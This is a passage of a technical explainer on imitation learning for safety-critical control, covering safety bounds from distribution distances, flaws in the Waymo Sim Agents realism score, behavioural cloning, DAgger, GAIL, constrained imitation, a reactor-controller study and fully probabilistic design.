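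The bound holds for every cost that depends on the recorded states and actions, including costs nobody thought of beforehand. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered only a list of features. But the bound is too loose to be much use for rare events. If an expert violates a limit on 0.1% of steps and the policy is at a distance of 0.02, the policy could violate it on up to 2.1% of steps, or 21 times as often. This happens when all of the difference consists of extra violations, as in the worked example, where policy B's distance of 0.01 equaled its extra chance of a crash.

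The same distance is much more informative about common behaviour. If the expert spends 30% of steps waiting at junctions, the policy must spend between 28% and 32%.

Guaranteeing that the policy violates the limit at most twice as often as the expert would require a total variation distance of at most 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so designers who work with KL divergence would need a divergence of at most 0.000002 nats. It would be very hard to show from samples that a policy with many possible states and actions is that close. If the limit can be written down, counting violations is easier. About 3,000 independent steps without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A real test would need more, because consecutive steps of a drive are not independent.

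### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, is a widely used public benchmark for distance from human driving. It scores "sim agents", the simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians that surround a self-driving car in tests. Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes the task as matching the distribution of real driving. Each recorded situation has only one recorded future, but a simulator can produce many, so the score measures how probable the recorded future is under the distribution of simulated ones.

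1. The model receives about one second of recorded traffic and a map. It simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 road users.
2. Waymo's software reduces the simulations to ten features. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, and the equivalents for turning. Three describe interactions: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision happens. The other three are distance from the edge of the road, leaving the road and running a red light.
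3. For each road user, the software builds a histogram of each feature from the simulated values. Ahmadi and colleagues describe histograms with 20 bins. Features such as speed pool the values from all time steps, while a collision or a departure from the road counts once per simulated future.
4. The software finds the bin that contains each recorded value and looks up its probability. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time and converts the result back to a likelihood.
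5. The final score is a weighted average over the features and over all the scenarios.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1. Suppose a recorded car spends half of the eight seconds at about 30 km/h and half at about 50 km/h. Then 32 exact copies of the recording would put a probability of 0.5 in each of the two speed bins, so the likelihood for speed would be 0.5.

The procedure resembles forward KL because it penalises a model most for giving little probability to something people did. The score therefore favours varied futures. Montali and colleagues found that one model scored 11% better with 32 different futures than with 32 identical ones.

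### Leading scores

Waymo's *Challenges* says that the company is not running formal competitions in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open. *DecompGAIL* (2025) lists these leading results from the 2025 test leaderboard:

| Model | Realism score | Smallest displacement error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 1.42 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 1.29 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 1.33 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 1.32 |

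The model with the highest realism score has the largest displacement error of the four. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (July 2026) reports a best realism score of 0.7855 among the models it compares. An exact copy of the recordings scores 0.8330, and a model in which everyone keeps the same speed and direction scores 0.3985. The best score is therefore about 89% of the way from this simple model's score to that of an exact copy.

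Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for RLFTSim, but they assumed a perfect result on red lights for every model to include older entries. Scores from different years are not directly comparable because Waymo has changed the features and how it calculates them. In the 2023 paper, an exact copy scored only 0.722. The leading models' scores are also too close for small differences to mean much. Ahmadi and colleagues put the standard error of their validation scores at about 0.0003, three times the gap between second and third place.

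### Human-likeness and the score

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Daphne Cornelisse, a researcher at New York University, examined the benchmark as a measure of human-likeness. Cornelisse writes that collisions and leaving the road each carry 25% of the weight, so half of the score depends on failures instead of ordinary driving.

Despite this weight, simulated road users can collide often without lowering the model's score much. If the recordings contain no collisions and every simulated road user collides in one of its 32 futures, or roughly once every four minutes of its simulated time, the likelihood for collisions falls to about 31/32 and the total score drops by about 0.008.

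Cornelisse tested how collisions affect the score by adding artificial ones to copies of the recordings. One collision in each of the 32 futures reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57. When the same number of collisions were all added to a single future, those after the first made almost no difference. The timing of a collision does not affect the score either. If the recording contains a collision near the start, a model that collides at every step can outscore one that never collides.

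In a random sample of 5,000 scenarios, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large around a parked car. Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver who follows every recorded path exactly but never collides or leaves the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

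The benchmark's purpose partly explains this result. Montali and colleagues argue that real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls, so a simulator that removes all collisions omits part of the distribution. That is a good reason to include bad driving, though not labelling errors, in the traffic around a car under test, but it is not a reason to include either in the policy that drives the car. Cornelisse acknowledges that Waymo did not design the benchmark to assess driving policies.

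Realism and safety can also move in opposite directions. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used written rules to steer a simulator away from bad actions. Collisions fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. More human data doesn't guarantee safer driving either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving with a policy that learned mostly by driving among copies of itself. A KL penalty kept that policy near a model trained on just 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among replayed human traffic, the imitation model caused collisions in 1.6% of cases and the other policy in about 0.7%. The replayed drivers could not react, so these rates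 may not carry over to real roads.

The benchmark also leaves out some of what makes traffic realistic. It excludes road users who enter the scene after the simulation starts. In longer simulations, according to *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026), simulators that keep adding road users are at a disadvantage, because those that do not have emptier roads, with fewer chances to collide, and so score higher. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* explains that the Sim Agents score uses a separate distribution for each road user. The score therefore does not directly measure whether behaviours occur in the right combinations, such as one driver giving way when another goes first, although its collision and distance features detect some wrong combinations.

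Researchers have started to train models directly on the score. Ahmadi and colleagues did so for RLFTSim and warn that scores may be levelling off partly because of flaws in the metric. Cornelisse recommends separating safety from human-likeness, with hard constraints against collisions and leaving the road. Cornelisse also recommends adding tests of timing and of how drivers yield to each other. Designers can easily write a rule against collisions, but much of careful driving is harder to specify, and they would still depend on a measure of distance from the experts for that.

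## Training a policy to imitate the record

The distance between a policy and the experts can be used to train the policy as well as to score it. A program adjusts the policy until the distance is small. Santana treats three procedures as the foundations of the field. Behavioural cloning needs only a log of demonstrations. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) also needs an expert who will say what to do in new situations. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs an environment where the policy can be run many times while it still performs badly. The three differ mainly in how they handle distribution shift, the gap between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learned policy meets.

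### Behavioural cloning

Cloning adjusts the policy to give each recorded action aₖ a higher probability in its recorded state sₖ. Over N entries, it minimises

−(1/N) Σₖ ln π(aₖ | sₖ).

Up to a constant, this average estimates the forward KL divergence between the expert's actions and the policy's in the recorded states. Designers usually hold out some complete runs, train on the rest, and stop when the loss on the held-out runs stops falling. The held-out runs must be complete because neighbouring entries in a log are almost identical, so a policy tested on the neighbours of its training data would look better than it is.

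Training carries no physical risk because the policy does not control anything until training ends, but the policy can be dangerous once it is in use. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) point out in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* that a cloned policy has no way to learn how to recover once it reaches a state that the demonstrations lack. The loss on the recorded states does not measure this problem.

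### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the expert's states, the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability εₜ at step t, and these probabilities average ε. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert would, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that the policy may be in unfamiliar states, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. The extra cost of using the policy instead of the expert is therefore at most

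Σₜ εₜ T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10, or a tenth of the highest possible cost of a run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach this bound. Over a run of 100 steps, an average error of 0.001 could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none later. If that mistake ruins the whole run, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the first one ruins the rest of the run, the expected extra cost is about 4.9. If each mistake affects only the step where it happens, it is 0.1. The loss on the recorded states could be the same in all three cases.

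Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. They trained a policy to imitate a human player, and it did not improve as the player recorded more laps. Most of the laps were very similar, and none showed how to get back from the edge.

### Interactive correction

DAgger collects the missing examples by letting the learned policy make its mistakes and asking the expert what to do about them.

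1. The expert performs the task, and a program clones the recordings.
2. The cloned policy performs the task while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds the new examples to the old ones and trains a new policy on all of them.
5. The designers repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that did best on validation runs.

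In step 2, designers can also let the expert choose the action at a random share of time steps and reduce that share each round. Otherwise the first policies may fill the dataset with states that later policies never visit.

A different argument gives the bound for this method. Suppose the learned policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Letting the policy control one more step raises the cost only if it picks a different action from the expert at that step. Let u be the most that one such mistake can add to the cost when the expert controls every later step. If the policy's error rate is ε in the states that it reaches itself, then handing it all T steps, one at a time, adds at most uTε, which is 0.1u in the example.

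If a mistake loses only one step, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for cloning. If recovery takes the expert the equivalent of five lost steps, the bound is 0.5. If nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as high as 100, which raises the bound to 10, the same as for cloning. Interactive correction therefore helps much more with mistakes the expert can recover from, such as drifting towards the kerb, than with irreversible ones, such as hitting somebody.

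The two bounds also use different error rates. A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's states may err far more often on the states it reaches itself. DAgger's guarantee requires that some policy in the chosen family do well on all the states collected. It also requires a loss function with a well-behaved single minimum, which neural network training generally lacks. The guarantee allows a constant extra cost, and the number of rounds it requires grows with uT, or with the square of uT when each round has only a few runs. DAgger did much better in practice. After 15 rounds of one lap each, Ross and colleagues had a policy that never fell off the track.

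The paper that introduced DAgger tested it on the platform game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A player trained only on the expert's recorded play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck there too, but the expert labeled those situations with the action it would take, and the policies learned to get out.

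A half-trained policy driving a real car can hurt people before anyone labels its mistakes. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) argue that access to an interactive expert or to repeated trials is often too expensive in safety-critical work, if it is possible at all. The labels may also be worse than the original demonstrations, because a driver who watches a recording and says how far to turn the wheel cannot feel the car respond.

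### A later bound for cloning

The classical bounds suggest that cloning needs far more data than interactive correction on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this gap is often smaller than it looks. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, and bounded the extra cost by

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest possible total cost of a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million candidates, 95% confidence, 10,000 demonstrations and a cost of up to 1 at each of 100 steps, this gives 1.4. Runs ten times as long raise it to 14, whereas a bound that grows with T² would rise a hundredfold. If R is fixed, as when a run simply succeeds or fails, the length of the run drops out altogether.

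The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. The chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once is the same whichever of them is in control, because they visit the same states until they disagree. The policy does as well as the expert on a run without disagreement, and worse by at most R on any other run. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces the chance of a disagreement in a run roughly in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is. The older result still holds, because T²ε is the worst case for a known ε, but designers choose how many demonstrations to collect rather than the value of ε.

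The result assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own. This assumption can fail if the log omits something the expert noticed, such as a pedestrian's posture. The linear growth also requires a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. If the expert's actions vary, as people's do, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and in the worst case that number again has to grow with the square of the run's length.

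Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on cloning for every family of policies. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for example when the family cannot represent the expert exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

### When actions are continuous

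The two classical bounds and the later one all depend on how often the policy picks exactly the expert's action. This measure works for discrete actions, such as pressing a button. But a learned steering angle will almost never exactly equal the expert's, so ε is close to 1 and the bounds are uninformative. For continuous actions, the important question is whether small deviations shrink or grow.

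Suppose the policy adds a new error of 1 millimetre at every step, and the system multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a. The deviation levels off at 1 centimetre if a is 0.9, but reaches about 138 metres after 100 steps if a is 1.1. The factor depends on the learned policy as well as on the machine. An expert may correct deviations well enough to keep a at 0.9, while for a policy that copies the expert's path closely but reacts slightly wrongly to deviations, a may be 1.1.

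In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that imitation errors can compound even in stable systems. In their examples, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially fast both under the expert's control and with no control at all. If the learned policy is also smooth, and is either deterministic or equally random in every state, its error when run can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The result holds for any algorithm that learns such a policy only from the expert's data, so a better training method does not help.

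The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which system produced them. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. Any policy of the restricted kind that imitates well destabilises at least one of the two systems.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type. Ordinary cloning built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, but over time all the learned policies did worse than leaving the controls at zero.

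For systems that are unstable when left alone, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any algorithm and any kind of policy that learns only from expert runs. The same work also shows that plain cloning limits the growth of errors if the expert can stabilise the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

### Action chunks and added noise

Two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows when each is enough.

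In action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts several actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. This can be safer than reacting at every step if the machine settles down by itself, because small deviations die away during the chunk and the policy has fewer chances to amplify them. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the length of the run. The chunks needed are fairly short. Predicting several actions but carrying out only the first gives no such protection. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate.

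The guarantee requires the machine to be stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only sets target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. A car with its steering wheel held still does not return to its lane, so the guarantee would not apply to a policy that outputs steering angles. Chunks also delay the response to anything new. With chunks of eight actions lasting a tenth of a second each, a car at 50 km/h would travel 11 metres before the policy used a new observation.

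Demonstrations have to be collected differently for machines that are unstable by themselves. In noise injection, the expert chooses an action and a computer adds a small random disturbance before the command reaches the machine. The log stores only the action the expert chose, so the policy can learn how the expert corrects small deviations without learning to cause them. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose for ALVINN, although a formula, rather than the expert, supplied the corrections.

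Zhang and colleagues add noise to only some of the runs, because noise shifts the average path slightly and a policy trained only on noisy runs keeps an error that more data cannot remove. Their proof also requires the machine and the expert to respond smoothly, and the expert to be able to recover from small disturbances. The method needs only one round of data collection. On a simulated running robot, training with sufficiently strong noise did about as well as more complicated iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse, partly because its early policies performed so badly that their runs were of little use.

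Adding noise moves the risk to the recording sessions, since someone has to disturb a real machine while the expert is controlling it. This is reasonable for small corrections on an empty test track, but nobody should do it during an emergency stop. Noise therefore does little to make up for the shortage of recorded emergencies.

### Matching the occupancy measure

Cloning copies actions state by state. Occupancy matching tries to make the policy spend its time in the same states, doing the same things, as the expert. The best-known version is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes its training loop:

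1. The current policy runs in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. A classifier, usually called the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. A reinforcement learning program uses the discriminator's output as its reward or cost, and updates the policy to look more like the expert. An extra term keeps the policy from becoming too predictable.
4. The loop starts again with the new policy.

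If D(s, a) is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the expert, the procedure solves

min over π, max over D: E_expert[ln D(s, a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, a))].

With a perfect discriminator, ln D − ln(1 − D) equals ln[ρ_E(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a)], the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the policy's. Kostrikov and colleagues use this quantity as the reward, so training minimises the reverse KL divergence between the two occupancies.

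In the log from the first section, the driver spent 1% of the time keeping speed near a pedestrian and 19% slowing down near one. Suppose a new policy spends 5% of its time on the first and 15% on the second. Its reward for keeping speed is ln(0.01/0.05), or −1.61, and its reward for slowing down is ln(0.19/0.15), or 0.24, so it learns to slow down more often. Once the policy's occupancy measure matches the driver's, every reward is zero.

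The same mechanism deals with drift. If the policy drifts to the edge of the road, where the expert never drives, it gets a very low reward. Reinforcement learning then changes the earlier actions that led there, even though no demonstration shows how to recover.

To learn this way, the policy must first drive to the edge of the road. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL needs too many interactions for many real applications, because every update requires new runs of the current policy. For a car or an aircraft, those runs must happen in a simulator, and the policy may learn to rely on the simulator's errors. The discriminator also detects rare lapses poorly, for the same reason that a classifier could barely tell policy B from the expert in the previous section.

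Off-policy methods try to match occupancy using runs that other policies produced. Earlier versions compared the expert with a store of old trajectories, which is a different quantity, so they could not guarantee a match with the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues' ValueDICE rewrites the objective instead:

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = min over ν: ln E_expert[exp(ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀, a₀)].

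Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's action there, and s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action of a run. The function ν is similar to a long-run score. The original formula contained an average over the policy's own runs, but with this substitution each step's terms cancel with the next step's, leaving only the first step. The program can therefore estimate the objective from the expert's transitions and a set of starting states.

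This removes the dangerous trial runs, but it assumes that the ratio between the two occupancy measures stays within fixed limits. The assumption fails if the policy spends time in states the expert never visits, as happens when it drifts. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to ValueDICE when it learns from the expert's log alone.

### Following constraints that nobody has named

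Occupancy matching can transfer a constraint without identifying it. Experts who never drive on a cycle path have an occupancy of zero there, so a policy that matches them stays off it too. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, combine this idea with an ordinary task reward. They want the policy to maximise

J(π) + H(π), subject to Dist(ρ_E, ρ_π) ≤ δ,

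where J is the task reward, H is the randomness of the policy, and δ is the permitted distance from the expert. Nobody tells the program what the constraints are or when it has broken one. If the distance is total variation, the inequality in the previous section shows that the policy breaks any constraint on states and actions at most δ more often than the expert.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SCOPIL, enforces the limit with a multiplier λ. λ rises while the policy is too far from the demonstrations, which gives imitation more weight relative to the task reward, and falls once the policy is close enough. The result depends on the starting value of λ, and they say the policy satisfies the constraints only "softly".

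In practice, SCOPIL measures distance by the cloning loss on the recorded states rather than by comparing occupancy measures. Papadopoulos and Vouros justify this with a bound linking the costs of two policies to the KL divergence between their actions. Suppose a shortcut runs along a cycle path. The loss penalises the policy at the turning, where the experts went straight on. If the reward for saving time is large enough to make the policy turn anyway, the loss adds no further penalty along the cycle path, because the experts recorded no states there. The method also assumes that the experts perform the task almost as well as the constraints allow. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it in a simulated marble maze, which is very different from traffic.

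### Disturbances

Even a perfect copy of the expert's policy can fail if the machine behaves differently from the one in the recordings, because of wind or a worn tyre for example. Gahlawat and colleagues split the gap between the expert's path and the machine's into two parts:

total gap ≤ gap from imperfect imitation + gap from disturbances and modelling errors.

One method trains the policy to match both the expert's actions and their derivatives with respect to the state. This addresses the difficulty of imitating continuous actions, because the derivatives show how the expert would react to small deviations. A second method uses a low-level controller that predicts the next state, compares it with the measured one, and adds a correction to the command. Together, the two methods bound the average distance from the expert's path in advance, without an interactive expert or a simulator.

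The guarantee assumes that the designers know limits on the size of the disturbances and modelling errors, and on how sharply the policies respond to changes in the state. It also assumes that nearby paths converge at a known rate under the expert's control. An engineer may be able to check these conditions when the expert is an algorithm flying a drone, but a log of human driving does not contain the derivatives. The result also bounds only the distance from the expert, so it does not rule out a collision if the expert flies very close to a wall.

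Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, added an explicit safe region. Their method trains the policy to imitate the expert under the worst distribution of states within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expert's path, and penalises it if the next state comes too close to the region's boundary. For straight boundaries, the required margin is ρ/√(δₛ/m), where δₛ is the accepted risk and m is the number of boundaries. With a 5% risk and two boundaries, the margin is about 6.3 times ρ.

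Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the safety term on a simulated drone whose expert flew in a circle that just touched two boundaries. Every version without the term entered the unsafe region, even with no disturbance. The version with it followed most of the circle but cut inside it near the boundaries. The penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. They chose ρ by experiment because computing it is still an open problem. They also had to write down the safe region, which designers often cannot do.

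### Imitating a reactor controller

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained neural networks to imitate a controller for a simulated pressurised water reactor. The reactor has to raise and lower its output as demand on the grid changes. The controller adjusts the amount of boron in the cooling water and must keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a fixed range.

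The expert is a predictive controller, an algorithm that repeatedly simulates the reactor's future and searches for the best sequence of commands that respects the limit. It works, but each 48-hour run takes almost six minutes of computing. The researchers recorded 260 runs, or about 80,000 examples, and then used DAgger to add 100 more runs for each network they tested.

Their proposed design processes slow variables, fast variables and expected demand in separate parts of the network before combining them. A variant also discourages duplication among the values within each part. They compared both designs with two ordinary networks, testing each of the four on 1,000 new 48-hour runs.

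| Network | Difference from the expert's commands | Runs within the limit, network alone | Runs within the limit, network assisting the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Ordinary, larger | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate parts | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Separate parts, less duplication | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

The network that matched the expert's commands most closely broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, more than twice as often as the network with separate parts alone, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing a less safe one. The network with separate parts alone was only slightly more accurate than the smaller ordinary network but had less than half as many failures.

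A 48-hour run contains about 300 decisions. If failures were independent and equally likely at each one, a 2.2% failure rate per run would mean one failure in about 14,000 decisions. A test of single decisions would need tens of thousands of examples to detect a rate that low. It might still miss it, because a command that looks almost right can cause a violation hours later.

In the last column, the network only suggests a starting point, and the predictive controller runs its usual search from there. This brought all runs back within the limit for three of the four networks. It reduced computing time by 16–18%, compared with about 94% when the network worked alone. Most of the time saving was lost because safety depended on the search. The study covers one simulated plant, and its tests varied the demand and the state of the core but not the design or condition of the reactor.

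### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the designers can still do after the first recordings.

| Available | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only a log | Cloning, with action chunks if the machine is stable by itself | The policy reaches states outside the log |
| An expert who can make new recordings | Cloning with noise in some of the runs | The noise disturbs a real machine |
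| An expert and a simulator | DAgger | Mistakes that the expert cannot undo |
| A simulator but no expert | GAIL | The policy exploits errors in the simulator |
| A trusted controller that can run in operation | The learned policy as its starting point | Little of the speed gain remains |

Designers who have only a log should first find out whether the machine is stable without feedback. If it is not, no training method can rule out errors growing exponentially, and new recordings will help more than a better algorithm. When an expert and a simulator are available, DAgger is usually preferable to GAIL because a label gives the right action directly, whereas a discriminator only scores actions the policy has already tried. An algorithm is a particularly convenient expert for DAgger because it can label thousands of states without the fatigue that affects human experts.

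If a single mistake can be fatal and nobody can undo it, u is large and interactive training loses much of its advantage. The reactor study's solution is then the most reliable, provided the trusted controller is fast enough to keep making the final decision.

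## Computing a controller from a target distribution

Designers who have a probabilistic model of the machine can directly calculate the policy whose behaviour is closest to the expert's, instead of adjusting a policy gradually through training. In *fully probabilistic design*, which Miroslav Kárný introduced in 1996, they describe the behaviour they want as a probability distribution over whole runs, covering both the operator's actions and the responses of the *plant* (the machine and its surroundings). They then compute the policy whose closed-loop behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from that target.

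### The objective

Let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the plant moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and let q(s′ | s, a) be the same probability in the target. The target also gives each action a probability q(a | s). A trajectory then has these probabilities under the policy π and under the target:

P = p(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Q = q(s₀) Πₜ q(aₜ | sₜ) q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

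The designers choose π, the only part they can change, to minimise KL(P‖Q), the reverse KL divergence between whole runs. Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, note that Q can come from data or from first principles. Designers can therefore take the target's actions from an expert's log and specify the desired outcomes themselves.

### Working backwards

The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so a computer can solve the last step first and work backwards. Let V(s) be the smallest divergence that the rest of the run can add from state s, with V = 0 after the last step. Each action has a penalty:

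ω(s, a) = KL(p(· | s, a)‖q(· | s, a)) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The first term measures how far the action's immediate outcomes differ from the target's, and the second adds the expected divergence later on. In each state, the policy has to minimise

Σₐ π(a | s) [ln(π(a | s)/q(a | s)) + ω(s, a)].

Now define

π*(a | s) = q(a | s) e^(−ω(s, a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ q(a | s) e^(−ω(s, a)).

Substituting π* turns the quantity to minimise into KL(π‖π*) − ln Z(s). Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and its value is V(s) = −ln Z(s). The computer uses this value in the calculation for the preceding step. To compute π*, the computer takes the target's probability for each action, shrinks it exponentially according to the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one.

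Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, point out that the method is equivalent to the linear quadratic Gaussian regulator, a standard controller, if all the distributions are bell curves and the target's are centred on zero.

### A risky action that survives

Suppose a car is at a junction, with one decision left in the run. The experts waited half the time and went half the time, and in the target distribution the next state is safe with probability 0.99 after either action. The new car accelerates more slowly than the experts' car. Waiting still leads to a safe state with probability 0.99, but going leads to one with probability only 0.90.

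Waiting has no penalty because its outcomes match the target. The penalty for going is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.144 nats.

Since e^(−0.144) is about 0.865, the policy goes with probability 0.865/1.865, or about 46%. The next state is unsafe 0.54 × 1% + 0.46 × 10% ≈ 5.2% of the time, compared with 1% in the target. Copying the experts' even split would give 5.5%, so the computed policy removes very little of the extra risk.

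The policy keeps going so often because the objective measures changes in the experts' actions and in the outcomes in the same units. Always waiting would match the target's outcomes perfectly, but would add ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for abandoning the even split. The computed policy adds only 0.070 nats. The formula also has no term for harm, so the answer would be the same if the two outcomes were "headlights on" and "headlights off".

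Making the target stricter helps surprisingly little:

| Unsafe probability in the target | Penalty for waiting | Penalty for going | Probability of going | Actual unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.144 | 46% | 5.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.596 | 36% | 4.3% |
| 0.0001% | 0.082 | 1.056 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | undefined | undefined |

Each hundredfold reduction widens the gap between the two penalties by only about 0.41 nats, because the target's probability enters through a logarithm.

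Designers could instead give outcomes more weight than actions. With ten times the weight on outcomes, the unsafe rate falls to 2.7%. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses separate weights for the policy and the plant's transitions. But in that paper the optimiser also chooses artificial transitions, which can be deliberately optimistic or pessimistic.

Kungurtsev and Russo replace KL divergence with Tsallis divergence, which has an adjustable parameter r and becomes KL divergence as r approaches 1. At the junction, their formula gives a divergence for going of 0.818 at r = 2 and 0.049 at r = 0.5, so it is more sensitive to the rare event at the higher value, although they describe values of r above 1 as less sensitive to rare events. Tsallis divergences do not simply add up over the steps of a run, so the computer has to repeat the backward pass until the policy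 stops changing.

### Adding constraints

A more direct remedy is to limit the policy explicitly. Classic fully probabilistic design had no such limits, and adding them was the main technical novelty of *On the synthesis of control policies from noisy example datasets* (Gagliardi and Russo, 2020). The fuller treatment by Gagliardi and Russo (2020), in *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets*, covers any limit of the form E[h(a)] ≤ H, where h is a function of the action and the average is over the policy. The solution gains one term:

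π*(a | s) = q(a | s) e^(−ω(s, a) − λh(a)) / Z(s).

The multiplier λ is zero if the policy already respects the limit. Otherwise the computer raises λ until the policy just meets the limit. If h is 1 for a forbidden action and 0 for any other, H is the highest probability the policy may give to forbidden actions, and setting H to zero bans them.

Limiting the probability of going at the junction to 10% requires a λ of about 2.05 and reduces the unsafe rate to 1.9%. It also raises V for the junction from 0.070 to 0.383 nats, so the policy becomes less likely to choose earlier actions that lead there.

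These limits apply to actions, but most safety requirements are about states. To keep a car out of a cyclist's path with such limits, a designer has to know which steering angles would put it there. Garrabé and Russo include a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set of states in their general problem, but drop it from the version with an explicit solution. Gagliardi and Russo leave such limits to future work. One difficulty is that the chance of being in an unsafe state ten steps from now depends on the policy at all ten steps, so the computer can no longer solve each state separately.

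Designers can also add a cost for unsafe states to the KL objective. In a routing example from Garrabé and Russo, the KL term represents a passenger's preferred routes and the cost depends on road or parking conditions. At the junction, a cost of 50 for each unsafe state reduces the unsafe rate to about 1.1%. But someone has to choose that value, which brings back the problem of designing a reward.

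### Demonstrations from a different or noisy machine

Since p and q are separate models, designers can estimate q from demonstrations on one machine and p from a different machine that they want to control. The demonstrations need not respect the controlled machine's limits, because the constraints apply only to the computed policy.

When the target comes from a different machine, the objective can penalise the correct adjustment, because the penalty compares what an action does on the new machine with what the same action did on the old one. Suppose the expert used a light pendulum, and a heavy one needs two units of torque to move as far as the light one does with one unit. Applying two units to the heavy pendulum reproduces the expert's movement, but the target for two units is the much larger movement that the light pendulum would have made.

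Ferrentino, Chiacchio and Russo (2021), in *Discrete fully probabilistic design*, reduce this problem by expressing torque as a fraction of the largest torque observed on each machine, so that "half effort" means something similar on both. This works when one machine is roughly a scaled-up version of the other, but a lorry's brakes and steering do not differ from a car's by a single factor.

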